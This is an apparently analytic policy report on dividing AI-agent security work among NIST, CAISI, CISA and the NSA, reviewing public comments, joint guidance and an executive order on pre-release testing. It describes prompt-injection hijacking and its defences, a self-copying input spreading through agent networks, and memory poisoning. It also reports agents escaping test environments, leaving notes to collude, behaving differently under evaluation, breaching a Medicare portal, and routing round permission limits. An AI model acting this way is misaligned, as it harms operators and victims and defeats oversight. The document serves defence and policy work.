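Booth and colleagues described their questions as complementary to CAISI's but distinct from them. However, they asked which controls prevent hijacking and which limit the damage afterwards, and CAISI had already asked much the same thing. The subjects are hard to separate, because an agent's permissions determine what an attacker gains by hijacking it. A security company that wanted to comment on hijacking now had two NIST offices to write to.

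The law firm Pillsbury (2026) listed three deadlines for its clients: 9 March for CAISI's request, 20 March for listening sessions on barriers to AI adoption, and 2 April for the identity paper. Unlike a large company, which can assign someone to all three, a small one probably has to choose among them.

The identity paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November talk by co-author Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments, invites more feedback and presents even a draft project description as a later step.

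### What the respondents wanted each agency to do

Siskind, Shea and Chernin (2026), writing for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, came close to the proposed split in *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. They wanted NIST to update its general standards for engineering, software development and security assessment, and to speed up work on its agent overlays. CAISI would set up a national capability for testing agents, probably with the Energy Department's laboratories, and CISA would open the AI-ISAC immediately. They reasoned that agents are software, and that the United States has already spent decades building a system for securing software.

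Another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, proposed a much larger role for CAISI in its reply. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) recommends that CAISI help develop standards for verifying agents' identities, a shared vocabulary for abnormal agent behaviour, ways to report incidents, and guidelines on how long companies keep records. General cybersecurity bodies do several of these jobs for other software. Hayum, Egan and Withers were answering a request from CAISI, so they may have addressed their recommendations to it without meaning to exclude anyone else.

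Anthropic wanted CAISI to lead on definitions and measurement, and to bring researchers and companies together. It advised NIST against detailed standards for individual products, because designs are changing quickly and a standard could lock in a poor design. Anthropic would have to follow such standards, so it has an interest in limiting their number.

The proposals differed most on how to handle information about incidents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* proposed that CAISI standardise a form for reporting incidents and near misses. Siskind and colleagues wanted CISA to collect incident reports through the AI-ISAC. In a separate paper from the think tank R Street, Haiman Wong and Tiffany Saade also favoured CISA, working with industry and sector regulators. These proposals are compatible if CAISI designs the form and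 CISA collects the reports, but someone would have to arrange that division of work.

### The argument for dividing the work

The case for the split has three premises. Most attacks on AI systems use ordinary weaknesses. General cybersecurity bodies already have the powers, contacts and standards to deal with those weaknesses. Some failures arise in the model, and finding and measuring them takes specialists. If all three are true, the general bodies should protect AI along with other software, and an AI institute should write targeted guidelines for the failures that need its expertise.

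CAISI would benefit most. With a budget of around $10 million, it cannot afford to write its own rules on passwords, logs and software updates, which NIST already has. It could instead spend the money on measurements that no other agency is making.

### Whether most attacks use ordinary weaknesses

AI systems have many ordinary weaknesses. Siskind and colleagues cite a security company's analysis of ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons that give agents new abilities, which found that 824 of about 10,700 add-ons, or roughly 8%, were harmful. Criminals have long spread malicious browser extensions in the same way, and the remedies are similar: checking add-ons before listing them and limiting what they can access.

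*Back to the Future*, by NIST's identity staff, describes two other mistakes that security staff have been fighting for decades. People share their passwords with agents. Developers give agents access keys that last for months and leave the keys in configuration files, where anyone who finds them can use them.

None of this shows that *most* attacks use ordinary weaknesses. Siskind and colleagues assert that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which somebody let the agent do something it should never have been allowed to do, but they give no figures. Anthropic acknowledged that its list of threats came from its own research rather than observed incidents, and thought phishing and ransomware were still more profitable for most attackers than attacking agents. The premise is plausible, but nobody can establish it without a decent count of incidents by cause.

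The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that ordinary controls largely determine how much damage an attack does, whatever starts it. Anthropic divides an agent into four layers: the model, the tools it can use, the "harness" (the software that runs the model step by step and passes its requests to the tools), and the computing environment around them. Suppose a model follows a hidden instruction to send out every file it can find. If it runs in a closed environment with one folder and no internet connection, it can do little damage. The same mistake would leak all of a company's files if the model had access to them and an open connection. Anthropic has a commercial reason to shift attention from models to how customers use them. But EchoLeak supports the point, since Microsoft's customers would have been safe if Copilot had been unable to contact the attacker's server.

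The weaker claim is enough for the argument, because general cybersecurity bodies should stay responsible for AI systems if their methods limit most of the damage, even when the attack begins in the model.

A critic could reply that the boundary will shift. In *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the Computing Community Consortium's blog, Mackoul (2026) called the security of agents "fundamentally different" in many ways from earlier cybersecurity problems. If agents become part of most software, an institute responsible for "AI products" would be responsible for most software, and most of the systems CISA tries to protect would contain AI models.

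This is a good objection to dividing the work by product, but it has less force if the agencies divide it by type of problem, as a defence described by Hayum and colleagues illustrates. Suppose an employee asks an agent to read Bob's email and tell him she will be at the meeting. Before seeing any outside text, one model writes a plan to read the email, write the reply and send it to Bob. Ordinary code then prevents changes to the plan, and a second model carries out the steps. A hidden instruction in the email cannot add a step such as "open the payroll folder".

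The agent still has to get Bob's address from the email, so the attacker can use the hidden text to supply a false address and ask for the employee's calendar to be sent with the reply. A framework called CaMeL deals with this by recording where each piece of data came from and applying rules before the agent uses it. Here, ordinary code checks the false address against an approved list and refuses to send the message.

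AI researchers had to work out this design, and model testers have to find out how well it works. But the final check uses a list of approved addresses, which any mail administrator understands. Once a defence like this has proved effective, NIST's cybersecurity staff can add it to the general catalogue and CAISI can move on. The division of work would then change regularly, so each CAISI guideline should have a date for deciding whether to hand over its subject. Some problems would stay with the specialists for longer, such as detecting whether an attacker has distorted a written summary, which no simple rule can do.

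### Existing powers, contacts and standards

General cybersecurity agencies have more powers than CAISI, since CISA can give orders to civilian agencies. CISA also has working relationships with power companies, hospitals and software vendors. It needs enough staff and influence to use these advantages, and Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quoted a former US cyber diplomat who expected it to have a secondary role at best.

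Siskind and colleagues found gaps in how three of NIST's main documents apply to agents. SP 800-160, a guide to engineering secure systems, gives no method for controlling what an agent does when it starts using an outside tool. SP 800-218A covers how developers build a model but not how organisations operate an agent. SP 800-53 assumes that a log can connect each action to a particular actor, which is difficult when agents create other agents and pass work to them. Siskind and colleagues still recommended updating these documents rather than replacing them. Their findings suggest that the existing standards do not yet adequately cover agents, but do not show that a new body would write better ones.

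If CAISI adds its own guidelines to the general standards, companies may receive overlapping advice. A company with one email agent could find slightly different recommendations on hijacking in an NCCoE guide, a control overlay and a CAISI guideline. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST not to assume that everyone has the resources of the largest technology companies.

This cost matters even though NIST's guidelines are voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam explain that a court may use a NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care in a negligence case, and that government buyers and insurers may require it. A small developer could therefore have to follow guidelines that no law requires, and pay someone to work out which version applies.

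NIST could avoid most of the duplication by covering each subject in only one document. CAISI's guideline on hijacking would cover tests and defences in the model, and cite SP 800-53 control numbers for permissions and logs. The overlay would refer to CAISI's test instead of describing another. Joint editing takes staff time and could delay both documents, but the extra work would fall to two NIST teams instead of several thousand companies.

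### Failures that arise in the model

The third premise has strong support. In its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by large AI developers, accepted that conventional controls can govern an agent's environment and tools. But it said the model and the harness both create risks that those controls were not designed for, and it called hijacking an unsolved weakness of language models. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that two respondents cited research in which attackers who adapted to a defence got past it more than 90% of the time.

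Hayum and colleagues explain that the usual way of fixing software works poorly for AI models. A programmer can trace a flaw in ordinary software to certain lines of code, change them and test the result. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and the flaw does not lie in any particular one. Developers can retrain the model, but they can judge the fix only by further testing, and it is hard to confirm that the flaw has gone or that the new behaviour holds in other situations.

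Groups of agents raise more questions of this kind. Hayum and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers put a harmful input, designed to copy itself, into the memory of one agent in a network of a million. The agents then interacted in random pairs, and after 27 to 31 rounds the input had reached all of them. This was close to the limit, because the number of affected agents can at most double each round, and doubling takes 20 rounds to reach a million. Real networks are less uniform and may have barriers that slow the spread. Testing which barriers work would require both models and computing power.

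Some failures in the model involve no attacker. *RFC AI Agent Security*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), argued that unreliable behaviour is itself a security vulnerability. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, it put the reliability needed for critical infrastructure between 99.9% and 99.999%. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would fail about once a day at the lower figure and about once every 100 days at the higher one. A buyer needs to know which of the two a product achieves, and a few hundred test runs could not establish that.

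Anthropic gave examples of damage caused by agents that worked as designed. In one, a user tells an agent to delete last month's emails and all emails from one person. She means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes everything that fits either. Another agent has no access to email, so it passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. A third cannot open the personnel system, so it works out salaries from budgets and offer letters it is allowed to read.

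These cases could easily end up as no agency's responsibility. Anthropic reviewed NIST's documents and found that each excludes such cases for a sensible reason. The taxonomy of attacks covers adversaries, CAISI's draft on misuse covers deliberate misuse, and SP 800-218A covers development. SP 800-61, the guide to incident response, gives seven examples of an incident, all of which start with an attacker. It also uses FISMA's definition, under which an incident threatens information or systems "without lawful authority", whereas these agents had permission for everything they did.

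Anthropic's reading of the law is a little narrow, because FISMA also counts violations of an organisation's security policies. An agency could bring the salary case under the definition by forbidding agents to infer confidential information. But few agencies are likely to foresee every such case, and the gap in NIST's guidance is real. It appears in documents from both the cybersecurity staff and CAISI, so the split did not create it. A split could still make the gap permanent if each side assumes that the other is responsible for closing it.

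Retrieval assistants could also go uncovered. CAISI's request excluded systems that look up documents to answer questions but do not act autonomously, and the NCCoE paper excluded retrieval systems too. Both exclusions probably applied to Copilot as it worked when Aim Security found EchoLeak. NIST's planned overlay for generative AI assistants should cover such products, but NIST has not published it.

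Specialists may also lose touch with the people who operate these systems. Anthropic complained that existing security benchmarks tend to test models in isolation, using artificial attacks and settings unlike those in which companies use agents. In its research on its own coding agent, experienced users let the agent act without individual approval about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. They had moved from checking every step to watching the work and intervening, a change that a laboratory could miss. A guideline that required approval for each action would suit new users but frustrate experienced ones.

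NIST's identity staff warn that approval steps can also fail because people tire of reading the requests. CAISI could measure how often a hidden instruction fools a model, but it would need evidence from workplaces to know how often the approval step catches the resulting action. The NCCoE could help because it works with companies and their actual products. CISA could help by passing on incident reports detailed enough for CAISI to reproduce the incidents.

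### Whether the specialists need their own institute

The premises show that the government needs specialists in AI models, but not that it needs a separate institute for them. CISA could employ a team of model testers, or NIST could move CAISI's staff into its cybersecurity divisions and give them the same work.

One reason to keep them together in CAISI is that few people can do this job, and several small teams would compete for the same people. Another is that CAISI already has access to models before release. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested several Claude models before release and tried to break their safeguards against misuse, and that this work had "materially improved what we ship". Other agencies would have to build that relationship again. Developers might also be less open with a tester whose colleagues can issue orders, but this worry is probably minor because CISA's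 orders bind only civilian agencies.

The main argument against a separate institute is the difficulty of passing work between agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* describes a hypothetical case in which a developer finds that its new model can discover and exploit vulnerabilities by itself, and tells a government coordinator. The coordinator passes the report to CISA, which confirms that some older systems are at risk and works with the developer and the operators on a response. The plan is sensible, but it works only if the coordinator knows whom to call and quickly sends enough technical detail.

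CAISI and CISA would likewise need a named contact on each side, an agreed form for reports and a time limit for urgent cases. Coordination between CAISI and NIST's cybersecurity staff should take less effort, because they share a director for now and already write some documents together. The case for dividing the tasks is therefore stronger than the case for dividing the organisations. Most of the benefit would remain if CAISI became a division of NIST's cybersecurity laboratory, provided it kept its testers, its agreements with developers and its own budget.

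### Eight tasks and who should lead them

The division below gives each task to the agency that already has the most relevant powers or skills. Some agencies already do the work listed for them, but no law assigns the tasks this way.

| Task | Lead | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity and permissions | NIST's cybersecurity staff | CAISI | Existing identity standards cover much of the problem. CAISI can test whether the limits hold when someone hijacks the agent. |
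| Security controls for agents | NIST's cybersecurity staff | CAISI | Agencies and their assessors already use NIST's catalogue. |
| Hijacking benchmarks | CAISI | NIST's cybersecurity staff | The tests need new attacks and access to models. Controls can then refer to them. |
| Reporting and patching flaws in AI products | CISA | CAISI | CISA runs the reporting platform. CAISI can check whether other models have the same weakness. |
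| Protection of model weights | NIST's cybersecurity staff | NSA | Weights are files on servers, and foreign intelligence services may try to steal them. |
| Incident reports and warnings to operators | CISA | CAISI | CISA has the contacts. CAISI can reproduce failures that began in a model. |
| Definitions of failures by authorised agents | CAISI | NIST's cybersecurity staff | Somebody who studies agents' behaviour should draft the terms, and incident responders should check that they can use them. |
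| Unclassified tests of models' hacking ability | CAISI | CISA | CAISI has agreements with developers. CISA knows which systems attackers could reach. |

The choice of lead agency is least obvious for model weights. A thief would probably get them through a stolen account, a bribed employee or an unpatched server. CAISI has no special knowledge of those routes, so it seems a weaker choice to lead, even though weights exist only because of AI. It could still advise on one unusual route, in which an attacker sends a model many questions and uses the answers to train a copy.

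Definitions of failures by authorised agents could be the hardest to manage. CAISI would draft the terms, NIST's cybersecurity staff would put them into the incident guide, and CISA would use them on its forms. A delay at any of the three would hold up the others, so NIST's director should set the timetable.

### Standards that NIST and CAISI could write next

The first standard should be a common method for testing agent hijacking, because other standards could then refer to it. CAISI has published research and improved test software, and both Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum asked it for more work on evaluation. The standard would have to set rules for the attacks and describe test environments that resemble real workplaces and that other testers can set up easily. Anthropic said that each realistic assessment currently takes custom engineering, so companies rarely do one and cannot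 easily compare the results. The standard should also require separate results for the model alone and for the complete agent, and specify what a model's developer must tell the companies that build agents on it.

A revised definition of an AI incident would take less laboratory work. NIST has listed updating SP 800-61 for AI as future work. It would need to decide when damage by an authorised agent counts as an incident, and set the threshold high enough that nobody has to report every wrongly deleted email. It could add a category for near misses, as the Foundation for American Innovation proposed, to cover cases such as a hidden instruction that a filter blocked. It would also need to specify which records an investigator requires, including the model's version, the text it read and the tools it used.

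Keeping those records will be controversial because some AI companies attract business customers by promising to store nothing. Hayum and colleagues suggested voluntary guidelines under which companies would keep basic data about agents' behaviour for a minimum period, perhaps 30 days, with strict limits on who could see it. The guidelines could cover times, tool names and permissions but not the content of messages. However, an investigator who cannot see a message may be unable to tell whether it hijacked the agent.

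The identity project could produce the practice guide that Booth and colleagues named as its eventual product. The guide would have to specify how to issue an agent's credentials, how soon they expire and how to cancel them quickly. It should cover delegation between agents with particular care. When one agent asks another to book a trip, for example, the guide should specify whether the second agent receives all of the first agent's permissions, receives only some of them or uses its own, and how the log records which person authorised the purchase. NIST's identity staff have pointed to draft industry standards that would narrow an agent's permissions each time it passes work on. Consumers' agents would probably need a separate guide, because a shop cannot control the account of an agent it has never seen.

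Siskind and colleagues also proposed adding procedures for agents to SP 800-53A, the companion volume that tells assessors how to check controls. The additions would have to explain how to test for hijacking, misuse of tools, false information planted in an agent's memory, and attacks that move from one agent to another. Memory needs a special procedure because an agent may act on harmful text weeks after saving it. An assessor could plant a false payment instruction in a document, let the agent save it, and return later to see whether the agent uses it. The procedures should also say which changes to a model are large enough to require a new assessment.

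NIST does not appear to have started on a standard for checking agents' tools, though Anthropic suggested that it describe good practice for toolmakers and the marketplaces that list their tools. The ClawHub figures show the need for a standard. It would have to cover tools that run on their maker's servers, because the maker can change them after a marketplace has approved them. It could require makers to announce changes, marketplaces to repeat their checks, and agents to stop using a tool as soon as a marketplace withdraws approval.

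## Joint guidance on AI agents from CISA, the NSA and CAISI

NIST has not yet published most of its standards for agents, but organisations that build or use agents already have two sets of joint advice from 2026. Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries released the first in May. CISA and the NSA wrote the second with CAISI and published it in October. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how cybersecurity agencies' advice on agents differs when they write it with an AI institute, although the documents also differ in subject and audience.

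### Advice for organisations that use agents

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), part of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) intelligence agency, appears to have led the May guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). CISA, the NSA and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote it. The NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 30 April, describing it as a project it was joining, and CISA (2026) announced it a day later. No AI institute signed it, and its long reading list includes nothing from CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute, although CAISI had been testing agents for more than a year by then.

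The agencies wrote the guidance for governments, infrastructure operators and companies that design, build, deploy or run agents based on language models. They advise organisations to begin with small, clearly defined tasks, use agents only for low-risk work, and never give an agent broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Organisations should also consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent. Under this advice, an agent that reads email from strangers should not also be able to open payroll files, whatever other controls are in place.

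The agencies sort the risks into five groups:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs.
- Design and configuration risks come from mistakes in setting it up, such as checking its permissions only when it starts.
- Behaviour risks come from the agent's own choices. An agent that has to keep a server running as long as possible might switch off security updates, because they require a restart.
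- Structural risks come from connections between agents and tools, through which one false output can spread.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which agent, person or design choice caused an action.

One example in the guidance involves several of these risks. A company lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers, and gives it wide access to the company's finances, email and contracts. Other agents come to trust whatever it produces. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy", a term from the 1980s for a program that misuses its special permissions because someone without them has tricked it.

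Most of the remedies are also old. An appendix lists measures that an organisation should have in place before adopting agents, including strong authentication, encryption, credentials that expire when a job ends, and a tested incident response plan. The main text adds a separate identity for each agent and human approval for actions where a mistake would be serious. It also recommends that agents be unable to alter logs. In another example, an insider asks a software update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because it can write to every file on the system.

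A smaller share of the advice is specific to AI. Developers should set out which instructions take priority, filter incoming text for hijacking attempts, and test whether an agent exploits loopholes in its goals. Toolmakers should describe their tools in plain, standard wording, because models choose tools partly by their descriptions and more often pick tools with persuasive ones. Testers also have to account for agents that behave differently during evaluation.

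The agencies admit that testing is a weak point, because small changes in wording can alter a result and tests only partly match the conditions in which companies use agents. They say these limits can make it "nearly impossible" to confirm reliably that an agent is secure, and they ask researchers to develop better tests and share the findings. CAISI had already published practical advice on testing, such as writing attacks for the particular system and trying each one many times. Since CAISI co-wrote the guidance, the agencies could have included this advice for readers to use straight away.

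The guidance is also hard to use. It contains more than 100 recommended practices. The agencies mark which sections suit developers, vendors and operators, but they don't rank the practices by importance, so a clinic with a single scheduling agent would have to work out for itself which ten or so to adopt first. NIST's draft AI profile does propose priorities.

ASD's ACSC and its partners argue that organisations should handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, because AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. This supports the first half of the proposed split. But the advice is about how an organisation should run its own security, so it does not show that governments can do without AI specialists. The agencies also write that the relevant standards are immature and that rules designed for human users do not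 always suit AI agents.

### Advice for companies that train and test agents

CAISI, the NSA and CISA published their guidance on 16 October, after a summer in which several AI companies' models escaped from test environments and reached outside systems. Johnson reported that many of those companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened.

Johnson and Hale (2026) both wrote about the *Key Practices* by NIST, NSA and CISA, although the press coverage could give the impression that the agencies had published two documents. Johnson described advice on securing test environments, while Hale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* listed ten practices for managing incidents. The advice Johnson quotes comes from the first of those ten practices.

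CAISI probably led the work. It is listed as the first author, NIST hosts the document, and the NSA (2026) again described itself as joining the project. The NSA took part through its AI unit, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. Two of the three groups involved therefore specialized in AI, one an AI institute and the other a unit within a much larger agency.

The intended readers are a small group: organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Companies that only use such agents may also find some of the practices helpful. The ten practices fall into five stages:

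- Prepare: build technical controls, and get staff ready to respond.
- Detect: monitor for unexpected activity, and check and protect the monitoring systems.
- Respond: collect, keep and analyse evidence, and shut down unwanted activity.
- Recover: verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.
- Report: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly.

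The practice on technical controls contains ten recommendations. Eight cite NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and a ninth cites SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response. Many are familiar security measures, such as giving each agent only the access its task requires, letting it connect only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway, and being able to cut it off quickly. The tenth, which has no citation, is to tell the agent clearly what its task is and what limits apply. This also has a precedent. Companies give written "rules of engagement" to the people they hire to test their defences, and the agencies use the same phrase.

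More of the guidance is new than its citations suggest, because some old measures now serve a different purpose. The agencies recommend that companies run agents on computers set up for one use and then discarded, and that they find and restrict the places where an agent could leave something behind. Defenders have long done this to stop malicious software from surviving a restart. Here, as Johnson explains, it also keeps agents from leaving notes for one another and working together in secret. The agencies advise companies to pay particular attention to any route by which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored. They also advise companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the company's own security. Security staff usually assume this of intruders but seldom of a product their colleagues are testing.

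Monitoring is harder to get right. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that leading companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models under test, because there was too much data for people to read. Johnson takes the guidance as a warning against relying on AI alone for monitoring. The passage he quotes is narrower, advising companies to test their controls with both people and AI before using them, and to let AI attack the controls only where a mistake could not harm critical systems. Experts who spoke to Johnson's publication favoured combining human oversight, technical controls and AI monitors. A strict list of approved addresses helps because it works even when nobody is reading the logs.

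The agencies also encourage companies to work with independent outside auditors and want executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Critics told Johnson's publication that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few small research groups, such as METR, and asked why the companies don't hire established incident response firms. An incident response firm can reconstruct which servers an agent reached and what it took, but a model researcher is better placed to judge why the agent did it and whether the next version would do the same. Either kind of auditor alone would miss something, so companies face the same problem within a single investigation that the government faces in dividing AI security work.

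### A definition for incidents that an agent causes

The most original part of the October guidance may be its definition of an "SI control incident". In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these compromise the policies (even implicit ones), controls or security measures that its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become one but did not.

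NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident concerns harm to information or a computer system. In a control incident, the AI system causes the problem. The same event can be both. For example, if a developer's agent breaks into another company, that is a control incident for the developer and a cybersecurity incident for the other company. The agencies also give examples of control incidents outside cybersecurity, such as an agent making unauthorised payments or moving machinery without permission.

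This closes part of the gap that Anthropic found in NIST's guidance on damage by authorised agents. Passing on a message through a calendar invitation, one of Anthropic's examples, would probably count as a control incident if it were significant, because the owner had implicitly decided that the agent should not send messages. Working out salaries from budgets might also count, depending on what the agent's owner had meant to keep from it. Deleting the wrong emails is harder to classify, because the agent misread an instruction but did not bypass any control.

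The definition excludes hijacking because the agencies count an attacker's hidden instruction as an instruction, so an agent that follows one has not acted "uninstructed". This avoids overlap with the older guidance, which already covers attackers. But in the first hours after an agent does something strange, investigators may not know whether it read a malicious email or acted without any prompting. A company would do well to have one team respond to both kinds of incident and classify them later.

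The guidance also leaves severity unsettled. The agencies advise each organisation to set its own criteria and scores for these incidents, and they list severity scores among the areas for future work. They note that some of the practices may apply only to incidents above a certain severity. If notification is one of those practices, a company would use its own scale to decide whether to report an incident.

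### What the agencies gained by writing together

The May guidance gave companies with offices in Sydney, London and Washington one text instead of several slightly different ones. The October guidance came from CISA, the NSA and CAISI, which belong to the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense and Commerce, respectively. Without joint guidance, a developer might have had to reconcile advice from each department.

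The two documents are less consistent with each other, even though CISA and the NSA signed both. The first uses the term "agentic AI" and the second "SI agents", because of the president's order on terminology. The first, from May, uses "rogue agents" for agents that an attacker has compromised, whereas the October guidance is about agents that misbehave without an attacker. The first gives the update agent that deletes the firewall logs as an example of a behaviour risk, but this would not qualify as a control incident under the second, because a malicious insider told the agent to delete them. A company that wants to record its incidents consistently would have to settle these differences itself.

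Combining expertise seems to have worked better in October. The document ties its new definition to the existing legal one and explains where they differ, which requires knowledge of both incident response and the behaviour of agents. Presumably, CAISI and the NSA's AI unit contributed much of the material on model weights and unsupervised agents, and CISA contributed experience of real intrusions. The agencies also published fairly quickly, within a few months of the summer's escapes, while NIST's control overlays for agents were still unpublished more than a year after NIST announced them. This comparison somewhat favours the October document, because it had a narrower subject and the agencies could leave difficult matters for a later version.

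Both documents are voluntary, and joint authorship does not change what any of the agencies can order. CISA could issue a directive requiring civilian agencies to apply parts of the May guidance to their own agents. Government buyers could write the ten October practices into contracts with AI developers. The outside auditors that leading companies agreed in December to hire could check whether those companies follow the practices. If the auditors published their findings, outsiders would have some evidence of compliance.

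### Whom a company must tell, and when

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, at least nine weeks later, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The case shows how long the owner of a sensitive system can go without a warning. Some of the delay may have come before OpenAI noticed the breach, since the dates don't establish when that happened.

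The October guidance came too late to help in this case, and it would not have settled the matter. It separates telling the affected parties from notifying the government, but here the affected party was a government. In a document by three American agencies, "government" presumably means the American one. OpenAI could have told the US government and left it to tell the Australian government. CISA and the NSA had contacts in Australia, having released the May guidance with the ACSC only weeks before the breach, but someone at OpenAI would have had to notify the US government first.

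It is unclear which American agency to notify first about an incident involving an AI agent. CISA has a playbook for voluntarily sharing AI-related security information, and it collects reports of ordinary incidents. CAISI may have tested the model and could help explain its behaviour. The FBI investigates computer crime. Practice 9 in the October guidance is titled "Notify Government", which doesn't specify an agency. The guidance is voluntary, so any recipient or deadline it set would be a recommendation. The Australian edition of the May guidance ends with the ACSC's telephone number and website for reporting incidents, but gives no such contact for the other five agencies.

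A compulsory American reporting rule is coming, but it was designed for a different situation. Under the 2022 law, critical infrastructure operators will have 72 hours to report incidents and 24 hours to report ransom payments. In July, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported that CISA expected to finish the rule by September. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it was still waiting for White House review on 10 November. By then, CISA had added details from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to its reporting form. These details can describe what an agent did inside a victim's network, but an investigator would also need to know which model it was and what its operator had told it to do.

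The law puts the duty to report on the organisation that suffers the incident. If an AI company's agent broke into an American hospital covered by the rule, the hospital would have 72 hours to report the break-in from the time it reasonably believed one had occurred, but it might not notice for months. The AI company could find the break-in much sooner in its own logs, but the rule would not require it to report an incident at another organisation. A useful duty for agent incidents would fall on whoever operates the agent, with the deadline running from when that operator discovers the incident. Congress would have to make notification compulsory, and its members have proposed several versions.

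A short deadline has drawbacks. Early reports are often wrong, and a company with enormous logs may need weeks to establish what its agent did. Its lawyers may also worry that reporting the break-in would admit liability. But the first notice can be brief, because the victim mainly needs to know which system the agent reached, when, and whether it still has access, so that it can fix the weakness and look for damage. A fuller account, with the model's version, its instructions and the relevant logs, could go to CISA later, and CISA could pass it to CAISI and the victim's national agency.

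That leaves the question of who counts as the operator. In the summer's escapes, the developers were running their own models, so they were clearly the operators. But often one company makes the model, another builds an agent on it, and a third deploys the agent. The third may see the damage first, while the other two hold the evidence. More than 400 people discussed such problems at a NIST workshop in May 2026. When NIST announced its report on the workshop on 2 November, about two weeks after the joint guidance came out, it still listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters to clarify.

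## Executive Order 14409 and testing before release

In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump assigned agencies their roles in testing powerful AI models before release. Section 2 of the order created the clearinghouse for software flaws. Section 3 covers AI models that are good enough at hacking to endanger other systems. It gives the NSA the largest role in testing them and doesn't mention CAISI, which had already completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models.

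### Who leads, who advises and who decides

The order as published in the Federal Register gives three departments a shared lead: the Treasury, the Defense Department through the NSA, and Homeland Security through CISA. They had 60 days to build a classified "benchmarking process" that measures how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, they had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers to let the government examine covered models early.

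| Task | Leads | Must consult | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the classified test of hacking ability | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National Cyber Director, president's science adviser, Commerce through NIST | Not specified |
| Set the threshold for covered models | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA's director, others in the Defense Department | NSA director |
| Design the framework for early access | Treasury, NSA, CISA, with developers | National Cyber Director, science adviser, Commerce through NIST | Not specified |
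| Submit a model | Developer | Nobody | Developer |

Commerce advises on the design of the test, but the NSA's director does not have to consult it about the threshold. CAISI could still have some influence because its acting head is also NIST's director, but that depends on one person holding both posts.

The order isn't entirely clear about what the NSA's director decides. One sentence covers the test, the threshold and the sharing of results with developers and researchers, and the next gives the director "such a determination". The most natural reading is that the director sets the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) took it to mean that the director decides which models are above the threshold, and Senator Budd's office that the director decides when to share results. In practice the director may well do all three, because the results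 are classified.

The 30-day limit on government access counts back from the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", the organisations that will receive it early so they can strengthen their defences. The order does not limit how long these partners may have the model before its public release, so government access could begin more than 30 days before that release. Some news reports incorrectly described the limit as 30 days before public release.

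An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who reportedly led opposition to that draft, said the change would let companies take part without delaying their releases. That is plausible if a developer hands over the model while still finishing its own tests and the partners have it only briefly.

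The order's threshold depends only on a model's hacking ability. CAISI also tests for dangers from chemical and biological weapons, and for how easily an attacker can hijack an agent. A model well below the NSA's threshold could still follow instructions in a stranger's email to send out a company's payroll files.

### Why the task might go to an intelligence agency

Public hacking tests mostly use flaws that have already been published, so a model may have seen the answers in training. The NSA can presumably set harder tests. It could give a model software in which NSA staff had found an undisclosed flaw, and see whether the model found it too. Publishing such a test would reveal the flaw to attackers. The agency also has secure buildings and staff with security clearances, so it can hold an unreleased model with less risk of theft.

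In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. In April, the NSA and CAISI had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model the company was holding back because of its hacking ability, but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

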